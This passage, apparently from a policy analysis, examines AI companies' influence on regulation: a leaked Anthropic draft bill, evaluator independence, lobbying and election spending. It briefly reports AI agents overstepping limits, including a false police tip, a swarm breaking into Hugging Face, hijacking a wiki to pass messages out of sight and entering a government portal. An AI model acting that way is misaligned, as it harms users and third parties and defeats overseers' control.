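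Seventeen days later, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Amodei notes with approval that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the president did not want new regulation. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the arrangement as relying on the public to trust very large companies to behave responsibly without formal government monitoring.

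Companies can use voluntary promises to delay laws as well as to prepare for them. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that California should not interfere with the federal effort, which it said included its voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Wiener had seen the same commitments as a reason to legislate. It will count heavily against the companies if any of them uses the September accord to oppose legislation, as OpenAI did with the earlier promises.

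The accord was also less voluntary than it looked. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". The demand had no statutory basis, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill might well comply.

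The statements of 30 November differed in how much they committed each company to. Amodei made the most specific proposal, that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman and Brockman wanted developers to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Hassabis endorsed human control, which committed him to little because hardly anyone opposes it. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen point out that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay.

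In his December post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support bills containing the main elements of his plan, and would favour federal preemption mainly as a minimum standard. Legislators will soon be able to hold him to this. He also warned that the company would sometimes disagree with safety advocates for reasons that might look selfish. Some advocates want the government to have a general power to block models. Amodei would make officials follow a set procedure, for instance by justifying each decision to a court. He argues that agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax because nobody makes them show their reasoning. He may be right, but Anthropic could also use a court hearing to contest any order against its own models.

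## What did Anthropic's leaked draft bill show?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The leak let outsiders compare the company's public statements with the text it was offering lawmakers. Safety advocates reacted most angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that commercial interests seemed to have won out over the company's professed concern for safety. When Anthropic published the policy framework behind the draft in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted the opposite criticism, that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

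Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. LawAI, a legal research institute, had called their June discussion draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework. The two bills look similar when summarized, because both would require outside evaluation of developers for catastrophic risk and preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

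Bills of this kind differ in whom they bind, who sets the standard, who pays the evaluator, who can stop a model, and who can tighten the rules later. These provisions need to be judged together, because a strict duty to undergo evaluation is worth little if the company can choose a lenient evaluator.

### Whom the draft binds

Sacks complained that the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describes the draft as a translation of the June framework. Under that framework, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development to be covered (Anthropic, 2026). If the draft kept that condition, small companies would be exempt.

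The spending test would close a gap in the state laws by fully covering a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product. But the revenue test is looser than the states' because it counts only revenue from AI, while the state laws count all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. A large retailer that trained a powerful model for its own use could avoid coverage until its research budget reached $1 billion.

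### Evaluators who certify themselves

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models and practices. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft has no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

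The leaked draft let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This rule gives independence only limited protection, because the developer can still replace an evaluator that criticises its models. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years. If it criticises the developer's newest model in the first year and the developer hires a gentler evaluator the next, it keeps the first year's fee but loses the other $18 million.

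An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such incentives matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some plants randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the results to the change in payment alone.

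Anthropic's draft does give evaluators one serious duty, which is to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. That is useful if the evaluator is competent enough to notice the risk and isn't worried about losing the client.

### What it would take to stop a model

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

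Cimino defends the numbers by pointing out that they come from California law, and Your AI Reference (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft used the same ones. But California law and Anthropic's draft use them differently. In California they define the dangers that a large developer must plan for and report on, so a high threshold mostly reduces companies' paperwork. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene at all, and it also requires the risk to be imminent, which makes the condition harder to meet.

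The summer's incidents show the difficulty. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked 53 users' images and entered a non-public Australian government health portal. This was an alarming loss of control, but it doesn't seem to have cost anything near $1 billion. The draft's test concerns the harm a model might do, so the Commerce Department could still have argued that worse was coming. But it would have had to persuade a judge, with these incidents as evidence, that a catastrophe was imminent.

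Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. When an American agency makes a technical decision, a court usually asks whether the agency reasoned properly from the evidence and doesn't redo the analysis. The department would also have to present a detailed case of its own, separate from anything an evaluator had found.

The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would very likely consider that harm anyway, since it would be the reason for the petition, but the developer's lawyers could cite the one-sided instruction when arguing against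 an order.

Together, these clauses are weaker than any one of them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the evaluator the developer chose would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would have little to take to court if that evaluator was lenient, and even a strict evaluator's findings would get no special weight there.

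Anthropic's draft may have offered more than its rival in one respect, because it would create a federal power to block dangerous models. In June, when Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft was already public, Anthropic said such a power went beyond any proposal then in Congress. But its own draft would also close other routes to stopping a model. It bars any other agency or official from suspending one. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a model would probably become harder than it is under existing law. He could be wrong if state courts would never have been willing to stop one anyway, but a safety bill shouldn't leave doubt about whether it makes models harder to block.

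### What the states would lose, and who could tighten the rules

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Cimino says it would also preserve whistleblower laws and the states' common law on liability, and would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour.

Hashim thinks the FRONTIER Act handles preemption in much the same way, apart from the clause on suspending models. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the June discussion draft spared state laws of general applicability but could override the three frontier laws. Some safety advocates thought even this gave up too much. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said the federal framework did not justify taking away states' ability to pass their own safeguards. So preemption by itself doesn't distinguish the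 two bills, and the quality of the federal rules offered in exchange for the states' powers matters more.

If Anthropic's draft had become federal law and overridden state rules on outside evaluation, it would presumably have replaced Illinois's yearly independent audits with an evaluation by a firm that had certified itself. The audits are one of the best provisions of the Illinois law, which Anthropic helped to pass, by Amodei's account.

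Congress often writes the main duties into a statute and lets an agency work out the details and update them. Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft also excludes the states, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, said that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim calls the rigidity "indefensible" because Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself as early as next year.

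Obernolte and Trahan's June text dealt with the problem by setting an end date. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, its audit requirements and its freeze on the broadest state powers would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Because states would regain those powers if Congress did nothing, companies that want a single national rule would have a reason to help pass a better one, whereas permanent preemption would let companies that are content with a weak rule simply wait.

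Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on companies' security, and with ways to handle models that escape containment and the risks of AI that automates AI research. Amodei had been stressing these dangers all year, and the duties would have applied to Anthropic too. Their value would have depended on whether evaluators could tell if a company was meeting them.

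### The draft and Anthropic's own framework

Anthropic has made most of the critics' points itself. In its June framework, it warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, much as the economists did in Gujarat.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
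| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, and perhaps licences | Self-certification and registration |
| Evaluators' pay | Government money or a pooled fund | Developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Grounds for acting against a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
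| Emergencies | Temporary orders before a court rules, or a faster lawsuit, as options | Commerce Department must petition a court |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered; possible agency rule-making | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| State laws | Preemption only after a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly | Preemption of state laws on disclosure, evaluation and reporting, and of state action to suspend a model |

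The framework offered several of its recommendations as options and said legislators might begin with a lighter version. One option was to make the agency sue before it could impose any penalty, so the draft's reliance on courts is not a reversal. The change in the evaluator's role is closer to a reversal. To prevent abuse, the framework suggested that the agency act on an evaluator's finding rather than its own assessment of the risk. The draft would have required the department to prove the risk itself, without relying on the evaluator.

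The most serious mismatch is on preemption. In June, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. The draft would override state law even though it was weaker than the framework.

### How Cimino and Amodei explained it

Anthropic at first defended the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

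Within days Cimino replied more fully on X. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a draft with a few of them. He said the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law, partly because Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development were too new. Cimino admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to support any AI law that didn't restrain regulation somewhere.

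He conceded less on blocking models. He thought that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to existing laws on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that weighing costs against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers like those, but that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the same for AI, so that the model would be taken down first and the case argued in court soon after.

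Amodei gave his account in December, in the long post on X that 凤凰网 translated. He said he had told his team to meet the congressional requests to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework and wasn't just displaying it in public. He also thought that, for the first time, a federal AI law might do more than override the states. He wrote that the text was never meant as a complete proposal, or even as a first draft of one. He took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had packaged the language so that it looked like a finished bill, and the preemption section was too broad.

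He also said he had not read the draft. If it had been a major effort to pass a law, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks discussing it in Washington. This explanation is believable, but the position is odd for a chief executive who had been asking governments for AI rules for years. In the same post, he says Anthropic has always advocated the same things to legislators as in its published proposals. He couldn't have known whether this was true of a draft he hadn't read, and the claim was wrong on evaluators, rule-making and preemption.

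Neither man explained why the evaluators could certify themselves. Cimino promised that states could set standards for the evaluators, which would help, but it would leave the federal standard without substance.

### Why would Anthropic write it this way?

Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect commercial interest. The weaker evaluations and the limits on blocking would reduce the burden on any developer the bill covered, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a court order against its newest model would have been very expensive. Proposing a law doesn't rule out self-interest, because with stricter state laws on the way, a mild national law that overrides them can be worth more to a company than no law at all. The better evidence in Anthropic's favor is the bill's provisions on security, containment and automated research, which would have cost it money and went further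 than the FRONTIER Act's requirements.

It is also plausible that Anthropic feared arbitrary government action, because it had just experienced it. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk, and in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction (LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the dispute). The Cato Institute recounts that the administration gave no public explanation for the June export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that two free-market analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, called that episode "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". This history gives Anthropic good reason to trust judges more than officials. Anthropic might also dislike licences for evaluators, since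 a hostile administration could refuse one to METR, which Sacks has accused of being too close to the company.

This would explain the court procedure and perhaps the missing standards. It doesn't explain the limits on the states, because no state had used a pretext to shut down Anthropic's models. The draft also wouldn't have prevented a repeat of June if Cimino is right that it left export controls and other national security powers in place. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government can't enforce rules against everyone. That may be true, but fear of losing access to customers is also partly a commercial motive.

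Cimino's remark about reluctant members of Congress suggests that the draft may have been a negotiating position, and a bill with no preemption might have had no chance. But someone who wants strong rules would normally start with a strong text and make concessions later. Mowshowitz similarly says that circulating a bill shows people what you are asking for. The FRONTIER Act makes this explanation harder to accept. A Republican had already sponsored that bill in July, with requirements for evaluators, so Anthropic had no obvious need to offer less. Republican leaders may have demanded more than Obernolte did, though, since LawAI noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of their party's leadership.

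That leaves poor internal control, which is Amodei's explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) summarises him as saying that the team went beyond its task. Haste could easily produce a preemption clause that was too broad. But if carelessness were the only cause, we'd expect some of the mistakes to have hurt Anthropic, for instance by giving the department too much power over it. The ones that critics found mostly favour the company. The cause was probably a mixture of self-protection and poor oversight. People who draft legal text for a company tend to protect it unless somebody tells them not to, and these drafters had recently watched the government shut down its products. Nobody senior seems to have checked the result against the framework. That is less damning than a plan to deceive Congress, but it doesn't change the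 text that congressional offices received.

### Which accusation fits

The draft fits the safety advocates' accusation that Anthropic uses its reputation for caution to get weak rules. It would have overridden a strict Illinois law with a milder federal one, although the leak doesn't prove this was the purpose. The draft also gives some support to Karpf's complaint about companies choosing their own supervisors, because a developer could have picked and paid an evaluator that no public body had approved.

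The draft bill fits Sacks's accusation badly. A company that wanted to use regulation against its rivals would want a blocking power that officials could use easily, especially against open-weight models. Anthropic asked for a power that would be very hard to use against anyone, including its competitors. Weak evaluations would also cost a newcomer little. Sacks's point about the threshold would matter if the final text covered small companies, but their duties would still be lighter than those he usually warns about.

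Anthropic may never publish a corrected version. Amodei wrote in December that he wasn't sure the company would draft legislative text again, and that a looser framework that members of Congress could borrow from might work better. If the company only supports or seeks to amend other people's bills, outsiders will have to judge it by the amendments it requests, which are easier to keep private than a whole bill.

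## What do spending records and studies of influence show?

Spending records cover the whole industry, unlike leaks of draft bills, which are rare and each expose a single company. Under American law, companies that employ federal lobbyists must report their lobbying spending each quarter, and political committees must report what they raise and spend on elections. Researchers have also begun to look for patterns of influence by interviewing policy experts and sorting through thousands of comments that companies and others have sent to federal agencies.

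### Lobbying in Washington

Older technology companies still spend much more on federal lobbying than young AI developers, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which uses the companies' own filings for April to June 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
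| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million.

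The developers' lobbying spending has risen quickly from almost nothing. Anthropic began lobbying only in March 2024. In the first half of 2026, it nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

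These sums are tiny for such companies. At the revenue rate Kahn cites for August, Anthropic takes in $1.97 million about every 16 minutes, so its lobbying budget is a poor guide to how much it wants from Congress. It is also unclear why Anthropic outspends OpenAI. Anthropic may want more new laws, but it also had more trouble with the government in 2026 and more reason to hire people who could help.

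In federal filings, companies must list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not whether they supported a bill, what changes they asked for, or how they divided the money among subjects. Anthropic's filing would look much the same whether the company had shown congressional offices a strict draft bill or the one that leaked. Meta's total includes its lobbying on children's online safety, where Issue One accuses the company of seeking immunity from families' lawsuits. Federal filings also don't cover state lobbying, so they omit the fight over SB 1047.

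The filings also leave out most influence that comes with personal access. Issue One notes that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI.

Even the spending totals vary by source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter going by POGO's figures, but $4.4 million going by Issue One's. The difference may come from fees to outside lobbying firms, which the client and the firm can both report. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts by subject instead, and finds that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is a better measure of interest in AI, but it still doesn't separate clients who want stricter rules from those who want none.

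### Two rival election networks

The industry spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and "dark money" groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Dark money groups spend on elections without naming their donors.

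Most of the AI super PACs belong to two opposing networks. Leading the Future favours light regulation and federal preemption of state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also major donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports friendly Democratic candidates and another that supports friendly Republicans.

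Leading the Future is the richer of the two networks. By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the other network. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that Anthropic did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that Public First Action opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post article by Earle (2026), reports that Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July.

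Some of this money is hard to trace. Molly White's newsletter on technology money in politics, Citation Needed, points out that Leading the Future works with Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Public First Action is also a nonprofit, and Anthropic's first gift to it became public because Anthropic announced it.

The networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million for him, though Earle puts the effort by groups linked to Anthropic at $10 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, and it isn't clear that Leading the Future's money made the difference. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the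 campaign trail* (2026) quotes Calvin, who noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result and who thought the group knew it was not responsible. Calvin is on the other side of the dispute, but the group's silence was odd, since it had got the defeat it paid for. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after attacking AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill.

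The November elections went badly for both networks. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, most of it before November. Among competitive general election races, they spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who received $4.8 million in backing from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever the AI groups did.

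A high success rate doesn't show that this kind of spending changed the results, because a group that wants grateful friends in Congress will give money to candidates who are going to win anyway. White's *Election results* found that crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in the primaries. In the competitive general elections, however, the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve races that news organisations called, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). These figures combine two industries, so the AI groups' own record may be better or worse.

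### What it means that AI money is on both sides

The side that wants less regulation seems to have several times as much money as its opponents. But Steinhauser was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," because Anthropic's $40 million is on the other side.

The split counts against the theory that leading AI companies promote regulation to keep out start-ups. If strict rules helped large developers in general, they should appeal to OpenAI's president, Brockman, as much as to Anthropic. But he funded the network that opposes them, alongside investors with stakes in many start-ups. The theory could still be true of Anthropic alone. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle interviewed, thinks it is: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." But the state laws that Anthropic's money helps defend put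 their main duties on companies as large as Anthropic and spare most of the competitors Lewis presumably has in mind.

The groups Anthropic funds spent heavily to support Bores, even though he had clashed with Clark over the RAISE Act. A company that wanted only obedient legislators could have found a more compliant candidate. However, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a group that opposes preemption without adequate federal safeguards, and by October it was showing Congress a draft that combined preemption with weak safeguards, so the donation was a poor guide to what the company would propose.

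Brockman's position changed in the opposite direction. He was one of the main donors to a network that wants light regulation, and in November he joined Altman in arguing for shared limits on superhuman AI. The two positions could be compatible if he wants national limits on the most powerful models and no state laws. He may also have changed his mind, or noticed that the spending was failing, as Altman had said publicly in October. Donation records don't show which explanation is right.

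According to Stan's figures, the two networks spent about $23 million on the New York primary for one House seat. A third candidate, who also wanted AI safety laws, won. Much of the spending cancelled out, which fits Tullock's account of rent-seeking.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, studies how companies use their influence, drawing on interviews with people who see it at work. Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were American. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked the experts what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed them a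 list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Meaning | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers pay attention to | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in official consultations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
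| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference because officials admire the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Lobbying filings cover only part of the second row, and nobody has to report use of the channel that experts consider most important.

Most of the experts interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and shifting duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them, a change Google and Microsoft had sought in Europe. They were less concerned that large companies would obtain strict rules to keep out rivals, the fear that dominated the public argument in 2023. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues warn that accusing people of capture during a debate can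 be premature. They doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations, citing Andreessen among others, because the accusers have interests of their own.

The study has limits as evidence. Seventeen interviews are enough to collect the main ideas in a small field, but the table counts how many interviews a channel came up in, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Wei also showed interviewees a list, and people tend to recognise items on a list. Many of the experts worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. The interviews took place before the disputes over SB 1047, preemption and the 2026 proposals for binding limits.

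The interviews offer only outsiders' impressions of companies' motives. Experts said that companies wanted "to look good", to keep regulation light, to make money, or to have rules that didn't keep changing. Agenda-setting in particular is compatible with any motive. When Amodei persuades a senator to think about biological weapons, he is setting the agenda, whether or not he is sincere or right. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation and widely agreed on only one, preventing harm, so two of them could disagree about whether the industry had shifted a law away from the public interest.

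### How businesses argue with federal agencies

US agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they make a rule. Scholars have worried that companies could use this process for "information capture", by overwhelming officials with more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that idea by counting the sources that people cite.

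The researchers found 40 federal consultations about AI, run by 10 agencies, with 13,698 comments in total. They removed very short attachments, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664 comments. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its work against 107 comments they had marked up by hand. They then sorted commenters into types and compared how much each type cited, adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation.

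In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may leave the formal arguments to them.

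Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, though the researchers had also expected this and an earlier study of public health consultations had found it. About 56% of the commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once. Just 38 organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. This comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, so the difference merits further study but is not yet a firm finding.

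These results count against the simplest version of information capture. They are less useful for judging AI developers, because "business" here includes every kind of company that commented, and we can't learn about OpenAI from a hospital chain's comment. Counting citations also misses the developers' real advantage, which is that they have information nobody outside the company can contradict. For example, a company may cite nothing when it tells an agency what happened in its tests of an unreleased model.

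Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, because the companies supply so little evidence themselves. That may be true of some companies, but a low citation count can't establish it. The paper's title borrows a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data don't record which policies a comment supports, so they can't show whether a commenter was a broker or an advocate.

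Measuring whether comments change anything is harder. According to the studies that Tran and colleagues review, agencies respond to comments, and businesses have had more influence on final rules than other groups. But in a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments to reject them, partly to protect the rule in court. Large computational studies find at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what they get.

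### Safety work as an alternative to law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use protective technology to escape regulation, a form of influence that doesn't require lobbying. A firm might train a model on synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) and then say that privacy law doesn't apply because no real person's data is involved. Safety research can also influence regulation. If a developer designs and runs the tests for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, legislators may decide that the industry's own standards are good enough.

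Yew and Judge's account of how safety work could serve a company politically is plausible, and OpenAI's appeal to its voluntary commitments when it opposed SB 1047 fits it well. But a political function that the technology can have doesn't establish why anyone built it. Filters that stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas are useful even if they also help the company politically. Voluntary safety work can also help legislators regulate, as it did with SB 53, when developers' safety frameworks gave them something to copy.

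Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) examines safety regulation itself as something an industry could capture. Like Yew and Judge's paper, it offers an argument rather than a measurement. Such arguments can help find weak points in a proposal before it becomes law, but we can't learn from them how often companies have exploited those weak points.

### Why influence is so hard to measure

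Suppose legislators are considering ten strict AI bills. Company lobbyists quietly persuade them not to introduce six. The other four reach a vote, and two pass. A researcher who studies the voting record will conclude that the industry loses half the time, when it has stopped eight of the ten bills. The six that nobody introduced left no text, vote or list of opponents. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping a question from coming up is a form of power as real as winning the vote on it, and Wei and colleagues cite them on agenda-setting.

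Even when a bill fails publicly, it is hard to tell how much lobbying mattered. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't settle this, and we can't observe what would have happened without the lobbying. Comparing spending with outcomes can mislead because companies often spend more when they face the threat of regulation. POGO connects the rise in AI lobbying with the prospect of greater regulation. If companies spend most when they are most likely to lose, heavy spending will coincide with defeats, and lobbying will look useless even where it helped.

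*Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is probably the most careful attempt to deal with these problems in American politics. They followed 98 issues in Washington, chosen at random from those lobbyists were working on, whether or not anything came of them. On most issues nothing had changed four years later, and the side with more money did not reliably win. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that companies can simply buy the laws they want, but less for AI policy, where the federal status quo is very little regulation. Opponents of new rules mostly need nothing to change, which is the usual result, while Anthropic and the safety groups need Congress to act.

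### Remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, creating independent funding for people who work on AI, requiring more transparency and stricter ethics rules, giving civil society better access to policymakers, and adding procedural safeguards. The first two seem the most valuable, because they would help whatever the companies' motives. An agency that can test a model itself doesn't need to decide whether to trust Anthropic's account of it. Independent funding would also address Karpf's worry that evaluators will come to depend on the industry or its investors.

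Better disclosure would be cheaper and quicker. Iowa already makes lobbyists declare whether they are for or against each bill. Congress could require the same of companies, and also make them publish any legislative text they give to its members. That publishing requirement would have made Anthropic's draft public without a leak. Disclosure rules would do little about agenda-setting, since a chief executive who publishes an essay about catastrophe is already as open as any such rule could require.

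## Does a company's self-interest discredit its warning?

Lobbying records can't show whether AI is dangerous. Many people nevertheless argue that Anthropic's warnings must be exaggerated because the company gains when people think its models are frighteningly powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls "existential risk" the company's marketing department. Trent doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and accepts that swarms of agents that write exploits and hide are a real security problem. Inferring that AI is safe from the company's self-interest is a mistake, although a related point is sound.

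### The fallacy and the good point behind it

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If the reason is that the speaker has something to gain, it is called a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies show that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. The studies are self-serving, but they could still be correct, and someone with the right instruments could check.

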